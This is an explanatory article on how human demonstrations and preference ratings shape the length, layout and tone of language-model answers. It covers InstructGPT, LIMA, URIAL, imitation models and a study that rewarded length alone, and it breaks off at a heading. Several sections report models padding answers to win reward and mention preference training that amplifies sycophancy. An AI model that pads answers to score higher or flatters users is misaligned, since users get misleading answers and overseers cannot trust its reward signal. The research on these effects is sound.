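# How Human Demonstrations and Ratings Shape the Style and Form of Language-Model Answers

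## How demonstrations and rankings train a language model

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Chat assistants such as ChatGPT are language models trained further on human-provided example answers, which the model learns to imitate, and on human judgments about which of several answers is better. Both carry information about content, such as what is true or what the user wanted, and both shape the form of the model's answers. Form here means an answer's length, layout, order, tone and wording, as opposed to what it asserts; style means only tone and wording. This further training has a large effect on whether an assistant answers a one-line question with one line or with headings and bullet points.

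The procedure became standard with InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI built on GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes data counts, rating screens and excerpts from the instructions to raters, so InstructGPT is a convenient case to follow from start to finish.

GPT-3 is a base model, meaning that OpenAI trained it only to predict text, most of it from the internet. A base model continues whatever text it receives. When the researchers asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it produced three more requests for stories. InstructGPT wrote the story. Post-training is all the training that turns a base model like GPT-3 into a model like InstructGPT. For InstructGPT, it took far less computing than the original training. The largest GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days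 (a unit of computing work) to train. For the InstructGPT model of the same size, training on demonstrations took 4.9 and reinforcement learning took 60.

### Demonstrations

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, selecting them with a screening test. One of their jobs was to write demonstrations, which are examples of how the model should answer. The training set contained 12,725 prompts with demonstrations. The contractors wrote 11,295 of these prompts, and the other 1,430 came from OpenAI's customers.

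Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then adjusts the model so that each token of the demonstration becomes more probable, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The objective treats a date, a bullet mark and a polite opening alike, so the writers' habits of style become part of the training target along with the facts. Half of the InstructGPT writers' answers to the contractors' own prompts were 18 tokens or fewer, and half of their answers to customers' prompts were 39 or fewer. A model that only imitated them would have been terse on similar prompts. Some researchers hold that demonstrations teach little besides format.

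### What raters see and choose

Writing good answers is slow. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that relative judgments of answers are often easier to collect, and most of the human input to InstructGPT consisted of such judgments.

An InstructGPT rater saw the user's instruction beside one model answer at a time. The rater scored each answer from 1 to 7 for overall quality and answered yes-or-no questions about it, including whether it failed to follow the instruction, would be inappropriate coming from a customer assistant, contained sexual or violent content, gave harmful advice, or expressed a moral judgment. The rater then ranked all the answers from best to worst, with ties encouraged between answers of similar quality. The training data covered 33,207 prompts with four to nine answers each. Each ranking yields between 6 and 36 preference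 pairs, and each pair consists of two answers to the same prompt and a label for which one the rater preferred.

None of the on-screen questions was specifically about length or layout, so raters could express views on these only through the overall score and the ranking. In its written guidance for the final evaluations, however, OpenAI told raters to count clear language towards helpfulness and overly long or rambling answers against it. While it was collecting training data, OpenAI asked raters to put helpfulness to the user first, but in the final evaluations truthfulness and harmlessness came first. Raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Because of cost, most comparisons went to a single rater, and a second rater would quite often have disagreed.

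Later systems kept the general scheme but simplified the rating interface. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (Hou, Niu and colleagues, 2024) describes the pipeline behind a Chinese chat service from Zhipu AI. Raters saw a prompt with two answers and picked the better answer based on helpfulness and safety. The company trained on 221,866 such comparisons.

The rater can also be a language model, called an LLM judge. Rafailov and colleagues mention work in which a language model labels the pairs and people contribute only a written rubric, and GPT-4.1 did the ranking for one of the experiments in *Alignment Tampering* (2026). Any bias an LLM judge has towards a particular form enters training at the same point as a human rater's would.

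### From choices to a score

People cannot rate every answer that a model produces during training. Developers therefore fit a second model, the reward model, to predict what raters would choose. It is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with its last layer replaced, so that it takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, r. The link between that number and the raters' choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

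P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being the rater's choice. If the scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring answer has about a 73% chance, and if they differ by 2, about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that raters would choose one answer over the other. A score has no meaning by itself, because adding 10 to every score for a given prompt changes no prediction.

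InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), against 175 billion in the largest model it helped to train. To test how well reward models predict the choices of new raters, Ouyang and colleagues split the raters into five groups and trained models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of raters in their training groups 72.4% of the time and those of raters in the left-out group 69.6% of the time. These rates are close to the rate at which raters agreed with each other, but the models still mispredicted many individual choices. Training also doesn't account for why raters chose an answer. If chosen answers tend to have numbered lists, scoring numbered lists higher improves the fit, whether the raters liked the lists themselves or their contents.

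### Training against the score

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. InstructGPT used an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), which ran for 256,000 rounds on about 31,000 customer prompts. This stage used no new human labels.

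Left to itself, the process would push the model towards whatever scores highest, including odd text on which the reward model is unreliable. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. It keeps the model near its starting point, the reference model, which is normally the model after SFT. The strength of the penalty is β. For reward minus penalty, the best possible model has an exact form:

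π\*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer, π_ref is the reference model's probability of giving that answer, and π\* is the probability after ideal training. The new probability is the old one multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score, then rescaled so that the probabilities of all answers add up to one. A smaller β makes these factors differ more between answers, so the score has more influence and the model moves further from the reference model. InstructGPT used a β of 0.02.

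In 85% of comparisons, raters preferred answers from the largest InstructGPT model to those from GPT-3, which has the same number of parameters (175 billion). They also preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with only 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3's.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same target without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula above to express the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities. Up to a term that depends only on the prompt, r equals β times the logarithm of π\*/π_ref. That term cancels in a comparison of two answers to the same prompt, so one can substitute the expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and train the language model directly on the preference pairs. Each step raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and the change is larger when the model ranks the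 pair in the wrong order.

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example of how this stage can change the form of an answer. He asked two versions of Tülu 3 70B, one trained with SFT only and one with DPO added, "What is reinforcement learning from human feedback?" The SFT version replied in four paragraphs of plain prose. The DPO version gave similar information with a numbered list, bold labels and separate blocks for applications and challenges. Its answer was also longer, although its developers had used a variant of DPO meant to control length. This comparison uses only one prompt, so it does not measure how large the change is in general.

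### How a mild taste becomes a habit

The two formulas together have a consequence that is easy to miss. Suppose that raters compare two answers equal in everything but length and choose the longer one 60% of the time. A reward model that captures this perfectly will place the longer answer ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405 above the shorter. Suppose also that the reference model gives the long form and the short form equally often. Ideal training multiplies the odds of the long form by exp(0.405/β). At β = 1 the factor is 1.5, and the trained model gives the long form 60% of the time, in step with the raters. At β = 0.1 the factor is about 58, and it gives the long form about 98% of the time. The same arithmetic for other tastes and penalties, always from an even start, gives these shares of long answers:

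| Raters who choose the longer answer | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 88% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

In this example, the raters reported a mild preference accurately and the reward model learned it exactly. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that, in general, the distortion remains even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. It notes that with no penalty, a 51-to-49 majority is enough for the language model to give the majority's answer every time.

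Giving the longer answer every time is the right policy if the aim is to please as many raters as possible with each answer, but it is a fault if the aim is to reflect the spread of preferences, since the 40% who wanted the short answer almost never get it.

The table shows the end point of ideal training, and real runs differ from it. InstructGPT's training stopped after a fixed number of rounds, and its objective also rewarded predicting ordinary text, so the last column shows the direction in which training pushed the model, not its actual behavior. Xiao and colleagues add that learned reward models are rarely perfect, and that dividing by β may partly correct score gaps that are wrongly scaled. If so, some of the apparent exaggeration would be a correction of the reward model's errors.

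The starting point matters as much as β. If the reference model gives the long form only 20% of the time, the same taste at β = 0.1 brings it to about 94%; from 1%, it gets to 37%. A form that the reference model never produces stays at zero whatever its score. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a general expression while studying a different habit, agreement with users' false beliefs. For any property that an answer either has or lacks, and with β as defined above, ideal training changes its share by

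p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z

where p is the share at the start, m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) among answers with the property, m₀ is the same average among answers without it, and Z is the average over all answers. The factor p(1 − p) is largest at an even split and vanishes when the model already does the same thing every time. The averages behave less intuitively. Because of the exponential, a few very high scores can dominate them when β is small. A form that typically scores a little worse can therefore still spread, provided that its best specimens score highest of all.

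Best-of-N selection can amplify a reward model's preference without retraining the language model. The system draws N answers, scores them and returns the one with the highest score. If half of the language model's answers are long, and the reward model scores every long answer above every short one, however slightly, a system that draws six answers will return a long one about 98% of the time.

### Where form can change

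An assistant might give long answers because raters preferred them, because the reward model inaccurately predicted what raters prefer, because optimization exaggerated a slight preference, or because the demonstrations were long. Each explanation requires different evidence.

Hou and colleagues found that their raters' labels favoured longer, well-structured answers. The labels alone do not show why, since longer answers often contain more useful information and raters may choose them for that content.

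The reward model has to generalize from those labels to answers no rater has seen, and it can make mistakes the raters did not. It may reward length itself, even when the extra words are padding. If confident wording and correct answers go together in the base model's output, the reward model will also learn that sounding confident is good, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). To weaken the link between length and reward, Hou and colleagues grouped their answer pairs by difference in length and balanced each group so that the longer answer won about as often as it lost. They report that biases in the reward remained.

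Optimization adds the exaggeration shown in the table. Shapira and colleagues stress that it can amplify a bias but does not create one, so the bias must come from the learned reward. Demonstrations set how common each form is in the reference model before any score applies.

A habit can pass through several of these stages. InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their instruction to reward epistemic humility had led raters to favour hedged answers, and that the reward model had learned this preference.

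## What demonstrations alone teach: LIMA and the tests that followed

Most assistants go through both SFT and preference training, so we cannot tell from their answers alone which stage produced a given habit. The model LIMA had only SFT. Researchers at Meta AI and three universities built it by training Meta's 65-billion-parameter base model, LLaMA, on 1,000 demonstrations (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, *LIMA*, 2023).

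### A thousand answers in one style

The team wanted varied prompts but answers in a uniform style. They took 400 demonstrations from Stack Exchange (a network of question-and-answer sites), 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from a dataset of language tasks. They wrote the other 200 themselves.

LIMA then edited its training examples for form. It kept only Stack Exchange answers of 1,200 to 4,096 characters and dropped any that used the first person or referred to other answers. It removed links and images but kept lists and code blocks. It replaced the usual opening of wikiHow articles, "This article", with "The following answer". Many of the answers written for LIMA acknowledge the question before answering it, because early trials suggested that this consistent format improved the model.

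LIMA tested what Zhou and colleagues named the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. "A model's knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining," they wrote, while alignment, their word for post-training, teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model has learned to continue forum quarrels, news reports and help pages. On this view, post-training mostly trains it to write like the help page, which should take only a small number of examples.

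The researchers collected answers to 300 new prompts from LIMA and five other models. Crowd workers saw one prompt with two answers and chose the better one, or said that neither was significantly better. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Claude's in 46%, Bard's in 58%, and in 65% for DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA also did better than a LLaMA model of the same size trained on 52,000 demonstrations.

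These percentages count ties in LIMA's favor, so raters strictly preferred GPT-4 in 57% of cases. The rival answers date from April 2023, so the rankings are out of date. LIMA and DaVinci003 also started from different base models, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. The comparison does show that a model could compete in human ratings without any preference training.

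An early version of LIMA often failed when a prompt specified the structure of the answer, such as a summary in bullet points. The researchers added six demonstrations with such requirements. The retrained model could then write a marketing plan under the headings a user asked for, although no demonstration contained one.

Zhou and colleagues also trained smaller models on different selections of data and had ChatGPT grade the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. Filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the average grade by half a point, while using up to 16 times as many examples barely raised it. But the grades partly measured layout. Under the grading instructions, only answers that used headings, bullet points or numbered lists could get a 6, and a complete and insightful answer with poor organization got a 5.

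### Comparing models token by token

Good ratings after 1,000 examples are indirect evidence for the hypothesis. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) examined directly which tokens tuning changes. They gave a tuned model a question and recorded its answer, taking the most probable token at every step. For each position in the answer, they gave the base model the question and the answer up to that point, and noted where the tuned model's next token fell in the base model's ranking. They called the position unshifted if the token ranked first, marginal if it ranked second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower.

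Across 1,000 questions, an average of 77.7% of positions were unshifted and 92.2% were unshifted or marginal, which leaves 7.8% shifted. Lin and colleagues reported a slightly lower shifted share, 5% to 7%, in three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models. One of the tuned models, Llama-2-Chat, had gone through RLHF. The other two, Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct, had only SFT, but their shifted tokens were about as few and of much the same kind.

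Most of the frequently shifted tokens were matters of style:

- "Hello", "Thank" and "Great" begin a polite opening.
- "Here", "including" and the figure 1 usually lead into a list.
- "However", "sorry" and "apolog" (the start of "apologize") introduce a warning or a refusal.
- "Rem", the start of "Remember", introduces a closing reminder.

Names, facts and figures mostly fell at unshifted positions, where the base model's top choice matched the tuned model's. The two models also differed less as an answer went on. Soon after the fifth token, the tuned model's choice ranked, on average, in the base model's top five.

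Tuning can change more of an answer than the 5% to 7% of tokens that count as shifted, because at each position the base model receives everything the tuned model has written so far. If that text ends with "Here are some common types:" and the number 1, the base model will very probably continue the list. One shifted token near the beginning can determine the form of a hundred later tokens that all count as unshifted. The count also gives a wrong digit in a sum no more weight than a polite opening.

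If the opening matters so much, a base model should give assistant-like answers without any tuning when its prompt sets the right style. Lin and colleagues tested this with URIAL, a method that puts general instructions and three example answers before the user's question. The examples restate the question in an engaging way, give a detailed list where one is suitable, and end with a short summary. LLM judges scored the models' answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities. With URIAL, the Mistral base model averaged 4.63, against 4.44 for the version Mistral had tuned with SFT. The 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 base model averaged 4.33 with URIAL, a little below its chat version's 4.47.

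With plainly written examples instead, the same Llama-2 base model averaged only 3.18. Part of this gap may come from URIAL's written instructions, which the plain version lacked. Factuality scores also rose with URIAL, from 3.56 to 4.16, although the model's parameters, and so its stored knowledge, had not changed. Either the fuller format drew out more correct information, or the judge gave credit for presentation. Lin and colleagues say that coding and mathematics may still require tuning.

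### When form passes for quality

Human raters can make the same error. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) studied models trained on answers copied from ChatGPT, then a popular and cheap source of demonstrations. They trained base models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on about 50,000 conversations that users had shared online, 27,000 answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges from public chat servers. About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitations with ChatGPT on 255 prompts, without knowing which answer was which, and rated roughly 70% of the imitation answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

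Accuracy told a different story. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 20 before the imitation training and 15 after it. The 7-billion-parameter version fell from 17 to 10. ChatGPT scored 31. What the models had acquired was ChatGPT's manner, which Gudibande and colleagues measured by comparing answers to the same prompts:

| Measure | LLaMA before training | After 150 million tokens of ChatGPT data | A second ChatGPT answer |
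|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Gives a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |

The last column shows how closely ChatGPT matches itself when it answers the same prompt twice, which gives a rough ceiling for the other scores. The imitation model nearly reached that ceiling on every measure. In one example, both models explained a technical method with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but ChatGPT's explanation was mostly correct and the imitation model's was wrong throughout.

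Gudibande and colleagues conclude that crowd workers who lacked expertise, or the time to check, mistook confident and well-structured answers for correct ones. Their explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not vary form and content separately. The imitation models also followed instructions much better than their base models did, and raters had good reason to reward that. The size of the accuracy gap is specific to the models of 2023.

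The same study found that demonstrations improved accuracy when they matched the task, which counts against the view that they teach only style. Training on 6,000 short factual questions and answers like those in Natural Questions raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 20 to 27.

*Long Is More for Alignment* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) went further and selected demonstrations by length alone. The researchers kept the 1,000 demonstrations with the longest answers from Alpaca, a set of 52,000 written by an OpenAI model. GPT-3.5-Turbo had given most of these only 3.5 out of 5 for quality. The researchers trained one copy of Llama-2-7B on them and another on LIMA's demonstrations, and had GPT-4 compare the two copies' answers. The copy trained on the longest answers won 46.3% of comparisons and lost 28.3%. Human raters, who were told to ignore length, preferred it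 to a copy trained on all 52,000 demonstrations in 71% of 425 comparisons.

A preference for longer answers among the judges doesn't explain the win over LIMA, because the two models wrote answers of similar length. LIMA's demonstrations were also more than twice as long as the selected ones. For the models that normally gave shorter answers, Zhao and colleagues blocked the end-of-answer token for the first 150 tokens, and their own model still won. That check is fairly weak, since a model that cannot stop is likely to pad its answer. A better test used Mistral-7B and changed the length through the prompt. The model trained on long demonstrations won even though its answers averaged 184 tokens and its rival's averaged 197.

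Zhao and colleagues then had GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrite the 1,000 answers, with a prompt that suggested adjusting the detail or adding bullet points. Training on the rewritten versions raised the model's win rate against GPT-4-Turbo from 3.16% to 6.00%, although its answers became slightly shorter on average. It averaged 56.4% on reasoning and factual tests, versus 53.1% for the base model, so the better-presented demonstrations did not reduce accuracy here. Zhao and colleagues say that length alone is not enough and that they do not know which features of the data mattered most.

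### Does uniformity itself help?

One candidate is the consistency of LIMA's demonstrations, which was imposed by hand. *SCAR* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2024) separates two things that can vary between demonstrations. Linguistic form covers function words, sentence structure, punctuation and layout. Instructional surprisal is how unexpected an answer's content is, given the prompt. For example, if the prompt asks about sorting algorithms, an answer that describes an unusual method has higher surprisal than one that describes a standard method.

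The researchers prepared several sets of answers to the same prompts. People wrote one set. A chat model produced another by rewriting the human answers, keeping the meaning but changing the form. The chat model wrote a third set from scratch, which made both form and content more predictable. The researchers trained one base model on programming answers and another on answers to general questions. The table gives some of their results. Correctness is GPT-4's rating of a sample of the demonstrations, and the win rate comes from an LLM judge that compared the trained model's answers with GPT-4's and adjusted for length.

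| Source of demonstrations | Correctness, programming | Programs that pass tests at the first attempt | Correctness, general | Win rate, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.70 | 26.6% | 4.14 | 1.9% |
| People, rewritten by GPT-3.5-Turbo | 3.70 | 29.8% | 4.00 | 3.6% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 3.45 | 31.0% | 4.16 | 5.7% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 1.70 | 26.4% | 3.48 | 6.2% |

The programming results deserve the most weight, because whether a program passes its tests doesn't depend on a judge's taste in prose. Rewriting the human answers without changing their meaning still made the model better at programming. Li and colleagues attribute this to consistency. But the rewriting also moved every answer towards GPT-3.5-Turbo's style, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of consistency from the effect of that particular style.

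Li and colleagues add that consistency cannot make up for seriously poor answers. The last row supports this for programming but suggests the opposite for general questions, where Llama-2-13B-Chat's demonstrations were the least correct of the four sets, yet the model trained on them had the highest win rate. The deficit in correctness was smaller than in programming, but a judge that compares prose may also have been less sensitive to it than a program test.

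Li and colleagues used these findings to build a tool that selects demonstrations for consistency and quality. An OLMo-7B model trained on 2,500 selected examples slightly outscored the official version, which was trained on about 320,000.

### How much of post-training is restyling?

Critics of the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis argue that most of this evidence comes from chat, where form matters a lot. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, trained Llama and Mistral base models on increasing numbers of demonstrations for tasks with checkable answers, including school mathematics and multi-step questions. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling as the number rose into the thousands. Accuracy roughly followed a power law in the number of examples.

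They also trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 demonstrations and another on 1,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions. The LIMA copy answered 14.7% of new problems correctly, and the mathematics copy 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, given LIMA's instructions for raters, preferred the LIMA copy's answers in 84.4% of cases and the mathematics copy's in 0.24%. On the multi-step questions, GPT-4o did favour the more accurate model, 57% to 20%. Still, the mathematics result is a serious problem for LIMA's original evidence, which consisted largely of such comparisons.

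Raghavendra and colleagues call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". Whether they have refuted it depends on what it means for a base model to have a capability already. They expect such a capability to appear in full after a few examples, but a defender could reply that it may still take thousands to bring out reliably. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) attributes this dispute to undefined terms and proposes measuring the program length needed to reach a given level of performance. Its experiments with the SmolLM3 and Olmo3 7B models found that post-training greatly shortened the programs needed for strong performance. On that account, post-training can contribute a great deal even when the base model already has the ability. The view that SFT mainly draws out existing abilities remains dominant, according to *A Layer-wise Analysis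 of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026).

In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much of alignment is superficial. A language model processes its input through many layers, and a final linear layer converts the result into scores for each possible next token. Chen and colleagues froze everything in a Llama-2 base model except this final layer, which they adjusted until the model's token probabilities were as close as possible to those of Llama-2-Chat. The adjusted model can choose different words, but it processes the question exactly as the base model does.

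This change alone removed toxic and unsafe answers as completely as full post-training had. It recovered on average 78% of the improvement on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, and 58% of the improvement in mathematics. It could account for almost all of the first ten or so tokens of an answer, where the base and chat models differed most. Its errors were often in calculation. In a problem about pastries, the adjusted model laid out the steps as neatly as the chat model did, but it added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894 instead of the correct 694, which the chat model got.

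Setting out the steps of the pastry problem changed the calculation as well as the layout, so the 58% shouldn't be read as the share of mathematical training that is only presentation. The base model had answered by adding up three unit prices. Once it wrote "To find the total cost" and took the items one at a time, it multiplied each price by its quantity. Llama-2-Chat had also gone through both SFT and RLHF, so the study measures their combined effect. LIMA's demonstrations, which include only 13 refusals, did not make the same base models any less toxic or unsafe.

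### What demonstrations can explain

A handful of demonstrations can teach a model a form, such as a layout, which it will then use on subjects the demonstrations didn't cover. But demonstrations are a poor explanation for a form that the finished assistant uses far more than its demonstrations did. InstructGPT's writers, for instance, mostly gave short answers, so if a model trained on similar material gives long ones, preference training is the more likely cause.

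It also matters who wrote the demonstrations. Gudibande and colleagues trained their models to imitate ChatGPT's answers, which OpenAI's preference training had already influenced. Their models therefore picked up a style that raters had helped to shape, even though they were trained without a reward model. Any model trained only on another assistant's answers may inherit the preferences of that assistant's raters in the same way.

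None of these experiments shows which features of an answer raters responded to, because the answers they compared differed in many ways at once. To isolate what preferences contribute, researchers must either measure the same model at successive training stages or reward a single property, such as length.

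## Longer answers: the experiment that rewarded length alone

Length is easier to measure than any other feature of an answer, and preference training for helpfulness usually increases it. It is less clear whether raters wanted longer answers and, if they did, whether they wanted the length itself or the extra information.

### The first length correction

OpenAI encountered this problem two years before InstructGPT. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts that included their writers' own short summaries. To limit the effect of length, the researchers kept only posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. They trained a model on these summaries with SFT and then used RLHF, with raters choosing between pairs of summaries.

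Raters preferred the summaries of the resulting 6.7-billion-parameter model to the posters' own about 70% of the time, but the model's summaries were also longer. To estimate the effect of length, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. It predicted each choice from the systems that had written the two summaries and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. With that logarithm set to zero, which represents summaries of equal length, the estimated preference fell to roughly 65%. Length explained a larger share, about a third, of the model's lead over a model of the same size trained only with SFT.

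Most of the preference therefore remained after the correction. But the reward model favoured longer summaries more than the raters did. Stiennon and colleagues had people edit summaries to improve them, then asked other raters to compare the versions. When the edit made a summary longer, raters chose the edited version 88.6% of the time and the reward model chose it 89.2% of the time. When the edit made it shorter, raters chose it 76.2% of the time, but the reward model chose it only 66.0% of the time. When the researchers trained too hard against an early reward model, the resulting summaries were long and poor.

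### Splitting the reward gain

Three years later, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked in *A Long Way to Go* how much of RLHF's effect comes from making answers longer. They used 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models and three sets of preference pairs. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to general questions. In Stack, the preferred answer to a technical question was the one with more votes on Stack Exchange. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers in each pair, following instructions such as a request for unhelpful output when it wrote the rejected one.

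| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | 19,600 | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| Pairs in which the longer answer is the preferred one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average answer after SFT, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average answer after RLHF, in tokens | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain found among answers of similar length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

For the last row, the researchers sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward in each bin before and after RLHF. Suppose 100-token answers score 0 and 200-token answers score 1, both before and after training, and training lengthens every answer from 100 to 200 tokens. The average reward rises by one point, but no bin improves. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82, but the gain within bins was only 0.02.

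Few WebGPT answers from before and after training had similar lengths, so the WebGPT comparison used little data. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the runs with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the models closer to their starting points. The gain within length bins then made up 15% of the total on WebGPT, 57% on Stack and 19% on RLCD. Stack's share may be higher partly because its answers were already close to the length limit and could not get much longer.

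The split measures gains in reward, not quality. It attributes any gain from moving to longer answers to length, even if those answers scored higher because they had more content.

### Replacing the reward model with a word count

The researchers then discarded the learned reward model and scored each answer by a formula:

R = 1 − |length/L − 1|

L is the target length: 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. An answer of the target length gets a reward of 1, and an answer half as long gets 0.5, regardless of content. The rest of the RLHF procedure stayed the same. AlpacaFarm, a set of 12 simulated raters built on OpenAI models, compared the resulting answers with the SFT model's on 500 prompts in each setting. Each cell below gives the average length in tokens and the win rate against the SFT model.

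| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with the learned reward | 230; 58% | 257; 58% | 94; 63% |
| RLHF with the length reward | 118; 56% | 252; 59% | 98; 64% |
| Length reward, no KL penalty | 167; 53% | 248; 58% | 163; 51% |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 141; 48% | 249; 57% | 117; 52% |

By this measure, a formula that ignores the question did as well as a reward model trained on tens of thousands of preferences.

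The simulated raters responded to more than length. On WebGPT, the model trained on the length reward produced 118-token answers and won 56% of comparisons, while choosing the longest of eight SFT answers produced 141-token answers and won only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty explains the difference. Repetitive padding would move the model far from its starting point and incur a large penalty, so the model may have learned to lengthen its answers by describing things more fully.

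One of the paper's examples, from ordinary RLHF with the learned reward, shows how hard it is to tell improvement from padding when an answer has both. The question was which mixture a strong magnet will separate. The SFT model chose paper cups and plastic cups. After RLHF, the model correctly chose iron nails and aluminum nails, then added a long paragraph about magnets and the other three options.

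No people judged the answers, which is an important gap in the experiment. The researchers warn that the simulated raters may favour length. The results show that a length reward can reproduce the gains that LLM judges credit to RLHF in these settings, but not that human readers would have been equally satisfied.

### Why the authors blame the reward model

The extra length could come from the reinforcement learning algorithm or from the reward it receives. Singhal and colleagues first tried changing the algorithm. The figures below are win rates against standard RLHF, so 50% means performing as well as standard RLHF.

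- Tripling the KL penalty cut WebGPT answers from 230 tokens to 120, but the win rate was 45%. It was 45% on Stack and 43% on RLCD too, where answers hardly changed in length.
- Rescaling the rewards by their running average and spread worked best on WebGPT, with 128 tokens and 49%. On RLCD it gave 82 tokens and 41%.
- Subtracting a penalty for length made training fail on WebGPT and Stack. On RLCD it gave 72 tokens and 44%.
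- Leaving long answers out of the training updates worked only on WebGPT, with 127 tokens and 48%.

In every successful run, answers were still longer than the SFT model's, and length still accounted for a similar share of the reward gain.

The reward models' scores tracked length closely. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and score averaged 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. In the training pairs, the longer answer was preferred far less consistently. On WebGPT, raters chose it only 55.7% of the time.

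To see how this happened, the researchers recorded the gap between the reward model's scores for the two answers in each training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs the gap stayed near zero, which means the model never learned to tell the answers apart. Where the gap was large, the longer answer usually scored higher, including in most of the pairs that the model got confidently wrong. The model seems to have learned from a small number of easy pairs that longer answers are better, and it learned little else.

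Reinforcement learning does not lengthen answers under every reward. Training with a reward model for harmlessness did not lengthen them. That model's scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, presumably because a short refusal is often harmless.

The most direct test was to discard preference pairs until the data were balanced by length, a correction that the ChatGLM team also tried. The results varied widely:

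| After balancing | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 → −0.13 | 0.55 → −0.09 | 0.67 → 0.62 |
| Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | 61.5% → 52.6% | 70% → 61.9% | 80% → 73.1% |
| Average answer after RLHF, in tokens | no result | 148 | 82 |
| Win rate against standard RLHF | no result | 57% | 44% |

On Stack, balancing produced answers shorter than the SFT model's 203 tokens, and the simulated raters preferred them to the long ones. This is the study's strongest evidence that the problem lay in the reward. On WebGPT, balancing removed the link between reward and length, but the resulting reward model was barely more accurate than chance. On RLCD, the link remained almost as strong as before.

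Different rewards led to different lengths under the same algorithm, which is convincing but limited evidence that the reward model is at fault. Noisy data may also help explain the WebGPT result. Always picking the longer answer would have been right 55.7% of the time, and the full reward model was right only 61.5% of the time. Perhaps the raters' choices contained little else that a model of this size could learn from fewer than 20,000 pairs. A 13-billion-parameter reward model was only slightly more accurate. If the choices were that noisy, the data would be as much at fault as the reward model, and larger datasets might reduce the problem.

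### Do people prefer longer answers?

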